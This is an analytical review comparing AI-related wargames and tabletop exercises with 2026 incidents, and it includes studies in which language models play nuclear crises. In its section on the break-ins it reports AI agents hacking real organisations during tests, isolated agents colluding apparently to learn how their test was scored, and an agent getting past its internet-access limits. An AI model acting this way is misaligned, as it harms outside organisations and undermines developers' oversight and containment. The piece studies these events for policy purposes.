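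The finding about China's posture is more secure, because an effect that shows up among so few teams is probably large. Even if none of the three treatments mattered, there would be about a one in seven chance of at least one significant result, but it's hard to believe that experts would ignore news that China was closing the airspace around Taiwan. However, the two versions differ in several ways, so teams could have been responding to Xi's speech, the claim on the sea and air, or whether the boats had left. These would matter differently in a real crisis, because leaders can see boats leave but have to trust their spies about a secret speech.

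Every team faced the same accident in the second move, which let the researchers compare responses fairly but left no way to tell whether more cautious rules would have prevented the killing. A team that had advised against using the weapon had to defend the consequences of a decision it opposed, and might have answered differently if the decision had been its own. The game stops after the teams answer, so it shows how Washington might first respond to an accident, but not whether China would retaliate.

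Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that their sample leans towards an American perspective, and the South American officers in Schneider's nuclear command game are a reason to take this limit seriously. A more important limit is that every team advised the country whose weapon had misfired. The response of the country that lost people matters at least as much to whether such an accident leads to war, but the organisers scripted that response.

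The one partial precedent is from 1999, when American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake, causing a diplomatic crisis but no fighting. As Joshua Keating notes in *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, relations between the two countries were friendlier then and China's armed forces were much smaller. The bombing also long predates the game, so it can't confirm anything the players did.

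### The Hoover game of 2025

Keating had played a version of this crisis from the Chinese side in autumn 2025, in a game at the Hoover Institution's Washington offices that he described for Vox in June 2026. The scenario was nearly the same, with missiles for Taiwan in May 2026, a carrier group and shots at an American helicopter. Players acted as vice chairs of the Central Military Commission, which controls China's armed forces, and advised Xi on whether to switch on a Chinese AI system that would coordinate the fleet's defences. The system had been 95% accurate in tests but had never been used in combat.

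Keating's team argued about the AI weapon and chose to use it with a "human in the loop", meaning a person had to give the final order to fire. All the other groups did the same. A few days later in the scenario, the weapon malfunctioned anyway and killed American service members. American politicians demanded retaliation, US ships began patrolling with Taiwan's navy, and Chinese intelligence reported that President Trump was close to announcing an alliance with Taiwan. The groups still kept the requirement that a person give the final order.

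This suggests that experts choose human control even when assured that a system is reliable. It fits the Stanford finding that accuracy made no difference, but it is much weaker evidence. Keating does not say how many groups there were, and the organisers asked him not to name or quote the other players, so the public record is largely one participant's recollection. The players were congressional-style staffers and China specialists from Washington, both Republicans and Democrats, and nobody knows whether Chinese generals would be as cautious.

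The script also had the system open fire without a human order, which the players had required as their main safeguard. Because the organisers scripted this failure to produce an accident, the game can't show how often the safeguard would fail in reality. A more informative game would have a second group act as the crew, facing a screen full of approaching boats, and record how often they approved a bad shot.

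### When people trust the wrong picture

An accident at sea shows why the people giving the order matter. On 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg was protecting an aircraft carrier during fighting with the Houthi movement in Yemen when it mistook two returning American jets for anti-ship missiles. According to Task & Purpose, the cruiser's missiles destroyed one jet as the crew ejected and narrowly missed the other. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), drawing on the Navy's investigation, reports that the carrier group's lawyer was the first of its staff to notice friendly markings on what the screens had shown as a missile. Then someone radioed, "Stop shooting at us." The Navy later removed the ship's captain.

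The Gettysburg's crew, rather than an AI system, decided to fire, and no foreign power lost anyone, so the incident does not test the Stanford or Hoover findings. But it shows that having a human give the order to fire offers little protection when that person misunderstands the situation.

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, American forces in the Middle East prepared to stop a Chinese ship because of a false report that it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* that the report had been produced with AI. This is probably the episode behind Biddle's claim that AI almost started a war between the United States and China.

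An analyst at Special Operations Command gave a chatbot a mixture of secret intercepts and public information, including details from the ship's manifest, according to The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*. The chatbot misidentified the cargo. The analyst used AI again to write up the result as a standard intelligence report, and officials treated it like any other. Armed personnel were ready to board and aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely at the report and called off the operation, according to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*.

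All these accounts come from one CNN investigation with four anonymous sources. The journalists could not establish what the ship was carrying or which chatbot the analyst had used. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, did not immediately answer a request for comment. One source's remark that the report "almost started a war" is an opinion about what China would have done, and a boarding might have led only to an angry protest.

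In *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, Keating (2026) calls the case a textbook example of automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system's output and overlook problems it hasn't flagged. Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer, told him that there had always been bad officers who didn't ask where their data came from. With AI, she said, "it's so much easier to be confident in the assessment". The case also fits Horowitz's expectation that people will trust a new technology too much at first.

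Keating describes the same habit in Gaza, where the Israeli magazine +972 reported that soldiers often acted as a "rubber stamp" for a targeting system called Lavender, despite evidence that it was wrong up to 10% of the time. That error rate falls between those of the two versions of the Stanford weapon. Keating also writes that outdated data in Maven probably caused the strike on the Iranian school, and that Maven's maker has since changed the system to recheck the underlying intelligence before it recommends a target. The extent of Maven's role remains in dispute.

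Experts asked to set policy in the Hoover game insisted that a person must decide, but people with that job, working quickly from a report that looked normal, accepted the AI's conclusions. Players decided whether to trust AI in general, while an officer at sea may not know that AI wrote the report he is reading. The people planning to board the Chinese ship apparently didn't know until shortly before the boarding was due to begin.

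The Stanford players changed their behaviour in response to China's posture, part of which they learned from an intelligence report about a secret speech. They knew their information would be limited and imperfect, but nothing in the scenario gave them a reason to ask whether a chatbot had helped write that report. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025) argues for using experimental wargames to study how AI that advises commanders might change a nuclear crisis. The Stanford design would suit this well. Organisers could give every team the same false report, tell only half the teams that AI had produced it, and count how many asked for a second source.

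### Scoring the findings

| Finding | Game | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A weapon's accuracy in tests makes little difference to the rules that officials recommend | Stanford | Untested |
| The crew's training makes little difference to those rules | Stanford | Untested |
| After an accident, officials' response depends on the other side's posture | Stanford | Untested |
| Officials who were firm before the accident mostly stay firm | Stanford | Untested |
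| Officials keep a human in the loop however dangerous the crisis becomes | Hoover, 2025 | Untested |
| False intelligence produced with AI brings American forces close to boarding a Chinese ship | Neither | Omission |

The omission is minor, since both games were designed to study a weapon, and a game about everything would teach very little. But the omitted event was a serious AI-related scare between the two countries in the year both games were set. The organisers deserve no credit for the matching year, because they just picked a date in the near future. They also had the carrier Abraham Lincoln sail towards Taiwan, when in March 2026 it was launching jets against Iran.

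Outside the games, at least one expert had described something close to the real danger. Rebecca Hersman, a former head of the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, warned in Keating's Vox article that leaders might make a hasty decision on bad intelligence if an enemy had tampered with the data feeding their AI systems. The near miss happened without any enemy tampering. The article came out in June, after the near miss but more than three months before the public heard of it.

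## Exercises on AI cyberattacks and the agent break-ins of 2026

In the Stanford and Hoover games, a government chose to use an AI weapon, which then misfired. Since spring 2025, RAND has also run exercises on a different kind of accident, in which AI agents (programs that use an AI model to carry out long tasks on their own) attack computer networks without orders from any government. Something similar happened in July 2026, when agents belonging to OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, broke into another AI company during a test of their hacking skills. No real event has come as close to the subject of any of the games on AI weapons.

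### RAND's "Day After" exercises

Ten to sixteen people meet for two hours, with no preparation. They usually act as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the American president in a crisis. A facilitator chairs the meeting as national security adviser. Players defend the interests of their office but needn't imitate anyone who has held it.

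In the first of two turns, a specialist briefs the players on a crisis. The players ask questions, discuss what the government should try to achieve, and weigh courses of action prepared by their fictional staff. In the second turn, the crisis gets worse or takes an unexpected direction, and the players repeat these steps. At the end, they review their first decisions. Some groups also "backcast", which means working out what somebody could have done to prevent the crisis.

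The scenarios are set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world that otherwise looks like the present. They are part of Infinite Potential, a RAND project on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI that could do any intellectual task at least as well as a person. RAND's researchers expect American policy on AGI to develop mostly in response to crises, because nobody knows enough to legislate in advance. So they use the exercises to find out what officials in a crisis would wish they already had.

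RAND calls these sessions both exercises and games, but they are tabletop exercises, so they can't show how rogue AI agents would behave. Two hours is also very little time to simulate a crisis that lasts a week or more.

Notetakers record the discussion, and RAND's analysts sort it into issues the players tried to judge, capabilities they wanted, and "playbooks" (plans written in advance). The analysts also note needs that the players never stated but that the discussion seemed to imply, so some of the published requests are the analysts' interpretation.

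### Robot Insurgency

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, which RAND held over two months beginning in spring 2025. The report came out on 22 October 2025, almost nine months before the OpenAI agents' attack.

Fifty people took part. Seven were current or former principals, meaning top government officials, and ten were current or former government staff. The other 33 were analysts from RAND and other institutions, 15 of them junior. The mix varied a lot between runs. Nine of the twelve players in the third run were junior analysts, while the fourth had three principals, eight staff and no analysts.

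The first turn is set in late 2025 or early 2026. A huge cyberattack has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power networks. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and intelligence agencies report similar attacks around the world. Nobody knows who is responsible. The players have to consider whether to take military action against states that may be involved and whether to shut down digital systems to contain the damage.

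In every run, the players began by asking who was behind the attack and whether China was involved. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to act quickly to head off further Chinese moves, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China at once to lock down networks before the AI spread. They saw that these responses were incompatible, since the United States could hardly rush forces to the South China Sea while asking Beijing for close cooperation.

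They therefore looked for steps that made sense whoever the attacker was. These included strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres the attacker might have entered, and planning how to disable dangerous robots, drones and vehicles.

Players in every run also worried about further attacks, and this uncertainty made them more willing to respond aggressively and to accept disruptive preventive measures. This finding is more useful than most of the requests because it describes how officials might behave rather than what they want.

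The second turn begins about a week later. Investigators have traced the attack to AI agents that nobody controls. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun taking over factories. They don't communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

Every group now wanted to strike back, but none was sure how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. Many players thought an effective response might already be nearly impossible. They wanted to capture and study copies of the agents, and they wanted someone to explain the agents' motives so that they could try to communicate with them.

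The table gives the number of runs in which players raised each of the main concerns.

| Concern | Runs (of 4) |
|---|---|
| Finding out who or what carried out the attack | 4 |
| Shutting down selected machines and infrastructure | 4 |
| Striking back at the agents | 4 |
| Backup systems for essential services | 4 |
| Working with other countries, including China, against a rogue AI | 4 |
| Using AI to defend against AI attacks | 4, though not every player agreed |
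| The public's reaction | 2 |
| Security and civil-rights risks of built-in shutdown switches | 2 |
| Communications that the agents could not compromise | 1 |

The last row shows that every group wanted to coordinate with companies and foreign governments on a large scale, but only one pointed out that the agents had probably got into the telephone and internet networks needed to do so. An institute that ran the exercise only once would have had a three in four chance of missing this problem. Green's role-plays support repeating games for the same reason.

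The players disagreed most sharply about the public's role. Some thought the threat might justify a kind of civil defence in which ordinary people destroyed machines that could be dangerous. Others thought vigilantes would wreck equipment the country needed for its recovery, and might make the damage worse. The two groups that discussed this did not settle it, but they agreed that the government needed a plan for talking to the public.

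The players were also unsure who should analyse a hostile AI. Most people with the right skills work for AI companies, so some players wanted a partnership with the companies and others wanted the government to build its own team. An agent that controls a machine's software might also control its off switch, so some players wanted physical switches. But many of the machines would be imports, so the government would also have to persuade foreign manufacturers to install them.

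### What to make of the requests

A wargame's finding that officials need better information, stronger defences and a plan would be true of almost any crisis, so it is hard to score. The best way to check such a finding is to restate it as a prediction that a real event could confirm or contradict. For example, "the government needs its own ability to analyse AI" becomes "in a real incident, the government will depend on someone else to analyse the AI".

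The four runs are also less independent than they look. The same institute wrote the scenario and supplied the courses of action, and its analysts read all the notes. They made small changes to the scenario between runs to sharpen the discussion. They also chose to emphasise the loss of control over AI, a risk whose form they admit is unclear. Some of the funding came from donors known for their concern about such risks, including Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, though RAND says donors have no influence over its findings.

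Smith and colleagues report the four runs together, so readers can't tell whether the group of officials decided differently from the group of mostly junior analysts. Some concerns came up in all four runs. That fits Schneider's impression that expertise matters less as questions become more strategic, but the players may simply have been responding to the same briefing.

### Cyber Surprise

RAND ran the exercise Cyber Surprise six times in 2025 with its own analysts, outside experts and, in some sessions, former senior national security officials. China is the main suspect from the start. *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, an article in the newsletter Faster, Please!, describes a scenario in which American intelligence discovers that China has an AI system, code-named LING MAO, that automatically analyses, writes and repairs software. As the system comes into use, American spies begin losing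 access to Chinese networks because it is fixing the weaknesses they relied on.

Over the next week, cyberattacks hit American manufacturers, banks and telecommunications companies. Taiwan suffers crippling disruption just before a major typhoon. The evidence points to Beijing but is inconclusive. The attacker could be the Chinese state, an AI system that has escaped its operators' control, or someone else taking advantage of the confusion.

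Many players wanted to escalate. They argued for sabotaging the Chinese system, or for using the remaining access to Chinese networks before it disappeared, and some raised the possibility of stealing the model. Several described the situation as "use-it-or-lose-it". They feared a lasting shift in the balance of power, and some thought this justified the risk of retaliation.

These players were much bolder than the experts in the CSIS games and the American players in Schneider's games, who opened cautiously. The likely reason is that players in the other games lost little by waiting, while in Cyber Surprise the United States lost some of its access with each day of delay. This is a guess, because RAND did not run a version in which the access stayed open. Such a version would be easy to run and useful.

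The players also complained that they had to make decisions without knowing how capable the Chinese system was, or how close American models had come to matching it. The second complaint is surprising, since somebody could have asked the American companies building those models.

### The loss-of-control games

A RAND report combines the results of 26 games, played between June 2025 and February 2026, on how institutions might cope if they lost technical control of AI while economic stability and public trust were also breaking down. The games used five scenarios: Cyber Surprise, Business and Civil Society, European Energy, Remote Control, and one on energy and geopolitics on the Korean peninsula. The report collects the issues, capabilities and playbooks that players thought they would need, so it has the same strengths and weaknesses as the report on Robot Insurgency. Because it covers a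 wider range of crises, a need common to all of them is more likely to be real and not the product of a single script.

Adding up the games in RAND's reports would almost certainly count some of them more than once. RAND's *Infinite Potential* report on economic and social effects also covers 26 games, played between April 2025 and May 2026, and one of its two scenarios is Business and Civil Society. RAND's *Infinite Potential* report on Europe covers 17 games held or set there between October 2025 and February 2026. The six Cyber Surprise sessions have their own report. All the games used the same method.

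A few findings recur across exercises on very different subjects. The report on economic effects recommends that governments learn to evaluate advanced AI themselves instead of relying on what the companies report. RAND's *Infinite Potential* report on "societal warfare" describes seven games about a Chinese campaign to exploit Americans' distrust of AI. Players struggled to identify who was responsible in time to act, and they thought the United States and its allies lacked the means to attribute such attacks jointly.

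### Exercises with officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three more exercises in the same format, one each for Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND Europe ran them with the UK's AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian AI research institute. In each exercise, 15 to 20 senior officials played members of their country's cabinet. They resembled the people who would make decisions in a real crisis more closely than most players in Robot Insurgency did.

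In this scenario, human criminals use FlowGPT, an advanced AI model that the government has publicly backed and funded, to carry out large-scale cyberattacks. In the second turn, a competitor releases an equally capable model with few safety limits. The new model is "open-weight", meaning that anyone can download it and run it on their own machines. The government could put pressure on the company behind FlowGPT, but it has no similar way to control a model that is already on thousands of computers.

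The officials spent much of their time debating whether they were in a crisis. AI-assisted attacks were becoming faster and more numerous, but it wasn't obvious when a routine problem for the cybersecurity agency became a matter for the cabinet. They wanted to agree on thresholds beforehand so that they could focus on responding during a crisis.

To act against FlowGPT's developer, ministers would have had to admit that their own policy had failed and accept the political and economic damage of opposing a company they had promoted. They also had no reliable way to judge the model's risks without the developer, which chose what to tell them and had reasons to play the risks down. Shamir and colleagues note that governments could use public funding and procurement contracts to make developers share more information.

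The officials' proposals for protecting critical infrastructure ranged from restricting access to the model to simulating attacks on important systems. They also had to decide whether to share intelligence about the threat with a few trusted allies or with many countries, perhaps including potential adversaries. Sharing with fewer countries makes leaks less likely but leaves the others exposed to the same criminals. The officials agreed that international cooperation was necessary but found the negotiations too slow to help during the crisis. On public communication, they preferred giving specific, practical advice to the organisations most at risk over staying silent or issuing a general warning.

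Shamir and colleagues published these findings on 1 July 2026. The attack on Hugging Face began ten days later.

### The break-ins

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data. The company disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July OpenAI found that a swarm of its own agents had probably carried it out, and moved to contain them. OpenAI gave its account in *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

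On 21 July, the day after OpenAI's finding, CSIS held a tabletop exercise on cyberattacks with members of two congressional committees. According to CSIS's *Red Kraken*, the members played the US government and an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine played the Chinese government. The exercise was about China, although the most pressing case that week involved an American company.

OpenAI's report came out on 26 August, together with reports by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (METR, August 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to understand how their test was scored, rather than to steal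 the answers.

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had also broken into three real organisations, during tests going back to April that it had set up incorrectly. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, July 2026) reports that malicious code from one of the models ran on 15 systems. *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (Reuters, September 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September.

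The longest delay was in Australia. An AI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June. The Australian government heard about it on 10 September, 84 days later.

The companies responded by stopping some of their own work. On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of the training that prepares its newest models for release, as Axios (August 2026) reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold until 28 August. Anthropic (August 2026), in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, said it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused riskier kinds of training for several weeks. Both companies slowed down while competing with each other, which players in games about AI races often assume won't happen.

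OpenAI had to stop again in September. On the 20th an agent in training got past limits on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and, by the 25th, had said that it would pause all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, September 2026) links the pause to this incident, while *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (Associated Press, September 2026) links it to agents that had probed American government websites during the summer. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of its next model, which hadn't reliably kept within its instructions in internal tests.

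Public institutions acted later. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into OpenAI in the second week of September, according to *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (Axios, September 2026). On 30 September an official at the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection and competition agency, confirmed an investigation of the whole industry. Axios reports that this investigation began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, so it can't have been a response to that disclosure.

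On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promise to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it (Associated Press, September 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). On 4 October Trump named Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force".

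| Who acted | What they did | Days after the attack began |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Disclosed the attack | 5 |
| OpenAI | Identified its own agents as the probable source | 9 |
| OpenAI | Announced a training pause | 38 |
| OpenAI, METR and Redwood | Published their investigations | 46 |
| US Senate | Hawley opened an investigation | About 60 |
| United States and China | Washington announced a channel for AI incidents | 76 |
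| White House and six companies | Signed the accord | 80 |

### Comparing the exercises with the break-ins

In Robot Insurgency, investigators trace a cyberattack to uncontrolled AI agents after about a week, and OpenAI traced the real one after nine days. But RAND's organisers wrote both the culprit and the delay into the script. The players listed a rogue AI as only one of several suspects, so the similarity is weak evidence of their foresight.

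The players correctly foresaw that the government would find it hard to establish quickly what was behind such an attack. They imagined public investigators working this out, perhaps with help from AI companies, but in July OpenAI, which owned the agents, did so. OpenAI could examine its own systems, whereas Hugging Face and the government could see only what the agents had done outside them. Attribution may therefore be fairly easy for the company that owns the agents and very hard for everyone else, and that company has the most to lose by speaking up.

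OpenAI spoke up within weeks. In the Australian case, the government went 84 days without knowing there was anything to attribute. The European officials' worry about depending on whatever developers choose to share fits both episodes well, though the organisers had partly prompted it by building some of this dependence into the FlowGPT scenario. METR's findings came from outside the company, but anyone who wants to study agents' messages and reasoning needs the developer's records.

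Smith and colleagues' players were also right that someone would have to work out what the agents wanted. METR's conclusion about the scoring of the test is that kind of analysis, but it came 46 days after the attack began, which would have been far too late for the cabinet in Robot Insurgency. The motive METR described was also much stranger and narrower than any the players had to consider.

None of the exercises had a player in the role of an AI company. In Robot Insurgency and Cyber Surprise, the cabinet makes the first decisions, and companies appear as possible partners. In reality, Hugging Face decided when to tell the public, and OpenAI decided when to contain its agents and when to stop training. The companies had been making the decisions for more than two months by the time the White House signed anything. The European scenario came closer because its ministers had to deal with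 a developer, but the developer's part was scripted.

A company in that seat would have shown players a different way to shut AI down. In Robot Insurgency they wanted to disable robots and unplug power stations, which is difficult and may harm the public, whereas OpenAI could stop its own training runs. The players' closest idea was to isolate suspect data centres. Stopping the developer would not have helped with the agents in the second turn, which had already spread around the world, so the players weren't wrong about their own scenario.

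The real break-ins also did far less harm than the scenario in Robot Insurgency, which begins with 26 deaths and failing infrastructure, so nobody doubts that the cabinet should meet. They were intrusions into computer systems, most of them discovered or disclosed after they had ended. RAND wasn't predicting 26 deaths, and one small incident doesn't rule out a large one. But Robot Insurgency left out the kind of incident that looks minor and matters because of what it reveals about the systems involved. The European officials' argument about thresholds suits this kind of incident better.

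In the exercise, players asked what attacks might come in the next few days. In July 2026, it would have been more useful to ask which attacks had already happened. Agents had been in the Australian portal since June, and Anthropic's models had been breaking into organisations since April. An exercise that opens with a public disaster doesn't raise this question, because every player already knows about the attack.

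The attack on Hugging Face took three days, less than half the gap between the two turns of Robot Insurgency. Governments responded more slowly than in the exercises, taking weeks or months. They had that time because the attack was over. The expectation that ministers would have to improvise at great speed did not fit this event, though it might fit an attack that continued while they were meeting.

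In every run of Robot Insurgency, players said that a back channel to China on rogue AI would help. *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, September 2026) reports that the United States announced a channel for AI incidents on 25 September, after Trump met Xi Jinping. The players had wanted such a channel in place before a crisis, but this one came after the Hugging Face attack. That attack ended before any government had reason to call another, so it doesn't show whether the slow negotiations that the European officials feared would have done damage.

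| Subject | Finding or assumption | Exercise | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Governments struggle to establish quickly who or what is behind an AI attack | Robot Insurgency | Hit |
| Attribution | Officials choose incompatible responses depending on whom they blame | Robot Insurgency | Untested |
| Reliance on the developer's information | Governments know only what the developer chooses to share | European exercises | Hit |
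| Who decided first | The cabinet decides first, and no player represents the companies | Robot Insurgency, Cyber Surprise | Omission |
| Scale of harm | An incident too small to alarm a cabinet has no place in the scenario | Robot Insurgency | Omission |
| Scale of harm | Officials lose time arguing about whether they face a crisis | European exercises | Untested |
| Allied coordination | International negotiations are too slow to help during the crisis | European exercises | Untested |
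| Speed | Ministers must improvise under extreme time pressure | Cyber Surprise | Miss |
| Speed | Officials who fear losing access to a rival's networks want to strike early | Cyber Surprise | Untested |

The miss is debatable, since the finding came from a simulated confrontation with China and the event was an accident in an American company's test. If the two are too different to compare, the finding is untested. The first hit is based on the public record, and the players were too pessimistic if American intelligence agencies knew before 20 July whose agents had attacked Hugging Face.

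The accord gives the European officials little of what they asked for. They wanted governments to be able to evaluate AI models independently and to have regular ways of getting information from developers. The accord leaves the checking to the companies and their auditors, so in the next incident the government may again have to wait for a company to tell it what happened.

Smith and colleagues plan to rerun Robot Insurgency with changes such as letting players attribute the attack quickly or assuming that the government has already invested in protecting infrastructure. If they assign these versions to groups at random, they could measure whether faster attribution changes what officials do. Another version, based on the break-ins, could have one player act as the head of security at an AI company who learns, an hour before the cabinet meets, that the agents belong to the company. The organisers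 could record how long that player takes to tell anyone.

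## Games in which AI models take the players' seats

Most human games have too few players and too few runs, because experts are expensive and hard to bring together, and nobody can play the same scenario fresh twice. Some researchers therefore use language models in place of individual players or teams. League and Dawson, analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, point out that a researcher can run hundreds of these games in hours, instead of dozens over months.

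Running more games only gives a more precise estimate of what the model does. League and Dawson compare this to weighing a steak a hundred times with the butcher's thumb on the scale. AI players are a good guide to people only if models and people make similar choices in the same game. The Stanford researchers checked whether they do.

### Models and experts in the same crisis

Lamparth and colleagues ran their Taiwan Strait crisis game with three OpenAI models from 2023 and 2024, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so the results are dated by the standards of current AI. In each game, a single model wrote the conversation of a six-person team, about 1,050 words per move, and then stated the team's decisions. Each model played 80 games, ten for every combination of weapon accuracy, crew training and Chinese posture.

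The two moves offered 21 possible actions in total, and the researchers compared how often the expert teams and the simulated teams chose each one. GPT-3.5 showed no statistically significant difference from the experts on 16 actions, GPT-4 on 10 and GPT-4o on 9. The least capable model came closest to the experts, so better models won't necessarily play more like people.

Even where the models appeared to match the experts, their choices may have differed. With 48 human teams and 80 simulated ones, the researchers had a good chance of detecting a difference if experts chose an action 30% of the time and a model chose it 55% of the time. They would have missed a gap of 15 percentage points more often than not.

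The models broadly resembled the experts. Like the experts, all three responded to China's posture but not to the weapon's accuracy. They differed more in the specific actions they chose. After the accident, every model was more likely than the experts to increase weapons production. GPT-3.5 was also more likely to call up reserves or start a draft, and GPT-4o was more likely to order special operations.

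Small changes to the instructions also affected the models' choices. When the researchers added the president's three priorities to the briefing, GPT-3.5 ordered ships to fire at Chinese vessels more often, whereas GPT-4 only became less likely to order them to hold fire. Longer simulated conversations brought both models closer to the experts' level of aggression but further from the number of actions the experts chose. The simulated advisers rarely disagreed, even when the researchers told the model that they should, a pattern Lamparth and colleagues call "farcical harmony".

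The most damaging result for anyone who wants to forecast people is that changing how the players were described made no significant difference. The researchers varied the profession, age and gender of the imaginary advisers, then described everyone on a team as a strict pacifist or everyone as an aggressive sociopath. In Schneider's nuclear command game, NATO players and South American officers behaved quite differently. Models that play pacifists and sociopaths the same way could not have revealed this difference.

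Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, argues more generally that AI players can't replace people, because people bring grudges, favourite colleagues and patchy memories to a game, and these also affect real decisions. She offers no experiment, and newer models may be better at playing a part. But the result on backgrounds supports her argument, and the 2026 studies did not repeat that test against human players.

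### Payne's nuclear crises

Payne (2026), a professor at King's College London, used no human players in *AI Arms and Influence*. Three models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of two invented nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

Payne based the two countries loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had far more warheads, the other a far larger army. On each turn, both models assessed the situation and forecast the opponent's next move. Each then announced an intention and chose an action, which didn't have to match it. They acted simultaneously. They chose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Payne gave each action a score that the models could not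 see. A single tactical nuclear strike scored 450 and all-out nuclear war 1,000.

Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95% of the games and threats of strategic nuclear attack in 76%. Eight of the 30 actions involved concessions, and no model chose one, even when losing. Three games reached all-out nuclear war. Gemini chose it in one. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose a slightly less extreme action, and a simulated accident escalated it to all-out war.

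Older models had shown the same tendency. *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts*, a 2024 brief from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, reports that all five models in an earlier simulation escalated in some form. The news site The Decoder quotes Schneider as saying "The AI is always playing Curtis LeMay", the air force general who complained that the Sigma games underrated bombing. She added that nobody really knew why the models behaved this way.

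Deliberate tactical nuclear use was probably common in these games, but the 95% figure is best read as an upper limit. Payne counts any action scoring 450 or more as tactical use, including the threats to destroy cities at 850 and 950, which a leader can make without firing anything. On three occasions a model made such a threat before either side had used a nuclear weapon. The count also seems to include accidents. Whenever a model chose a nuclear action, the software had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with a more severe one, and at least one accident occurred in 86% of the games. King's College London's press release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), applies the figure to nuclear signalling and threats instead.

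Payne's rules also rewarded escalation. After each turn, territory went to the side that had taken the more severe action, and the wider the gap, the more it gained. A model that answered a nuclear strike with a diplomatic protest would therefore lose ground automatically, and a side that gained enough territory won outright. One country always had the role of aggressor. The scenarios included warnings to leaders that backing down would look weak, and one stated that whoever struck first would probably survive. Human experts playing by these rules might have used nuclear weapons far more often than they usually do in games, but this is unknown because Payne had no human players.

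The rules can't be the whole explanation, though, because the three models behaved differently under them. In a scenario about whether allies could rely on their protector, Claude and Gemini reached threats against cities and finished the game in 16 turns. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played the same scenario for all 40 turns and never went beyond announcing that they were considering nuclear weapons.

GPT-5.2 reached Payne's threshold for tactical use in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. Payne suspects that the model's restraint in games without a deadline comes from training in which people reward a model for harmless answers, and that a deadline can overcome that restraint. But the games with deadlines also had different stories, including the one that urged a first strike, and he acknowledges that he can't fully separate the two effects. He also says that 21 games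 are too few for statistical confidence in all his findings.

### Why the models escalate

League and Dawson expected to see the same escalation when they ran their own games. In these, two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, confronted each other over a long-standing border dispute. The AI players set their own aims and described their moves in their own words instead of choosing from a list. Over several turns the two states avoided war, although they carried out nuclear demonstrations. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons to raise the stakes. The states again avoided war, this time without any demonstrations.

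For the third version, League and Dawson told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms. This time the AI players used nuclear weapons. League and Dawson suggest that AI players escalate because of the objectives a game gives them, rather than because of something in the models.

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, had proposed a different cause, the texts models learn from. The classic books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and much less has been written about how to end a war or live with a defeat. Governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, since deterrence depends on being believed, and officials' private doubts rarely become public. A model trained on the public record would therefore learn a lot about escalating and little about stopping.

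This is plausible, and Panda and Reddie claim no more than that. But they cite Payne as suggesting that training with human feedback makes models escalate, when he thinks it restrains GPT-5.2. Their explanation also does not easily account for League and Dawson's first two versions, in which models with the same sort of training found ways out. It could still be right if training gives a model a habit that appears only when the model has certain goals.

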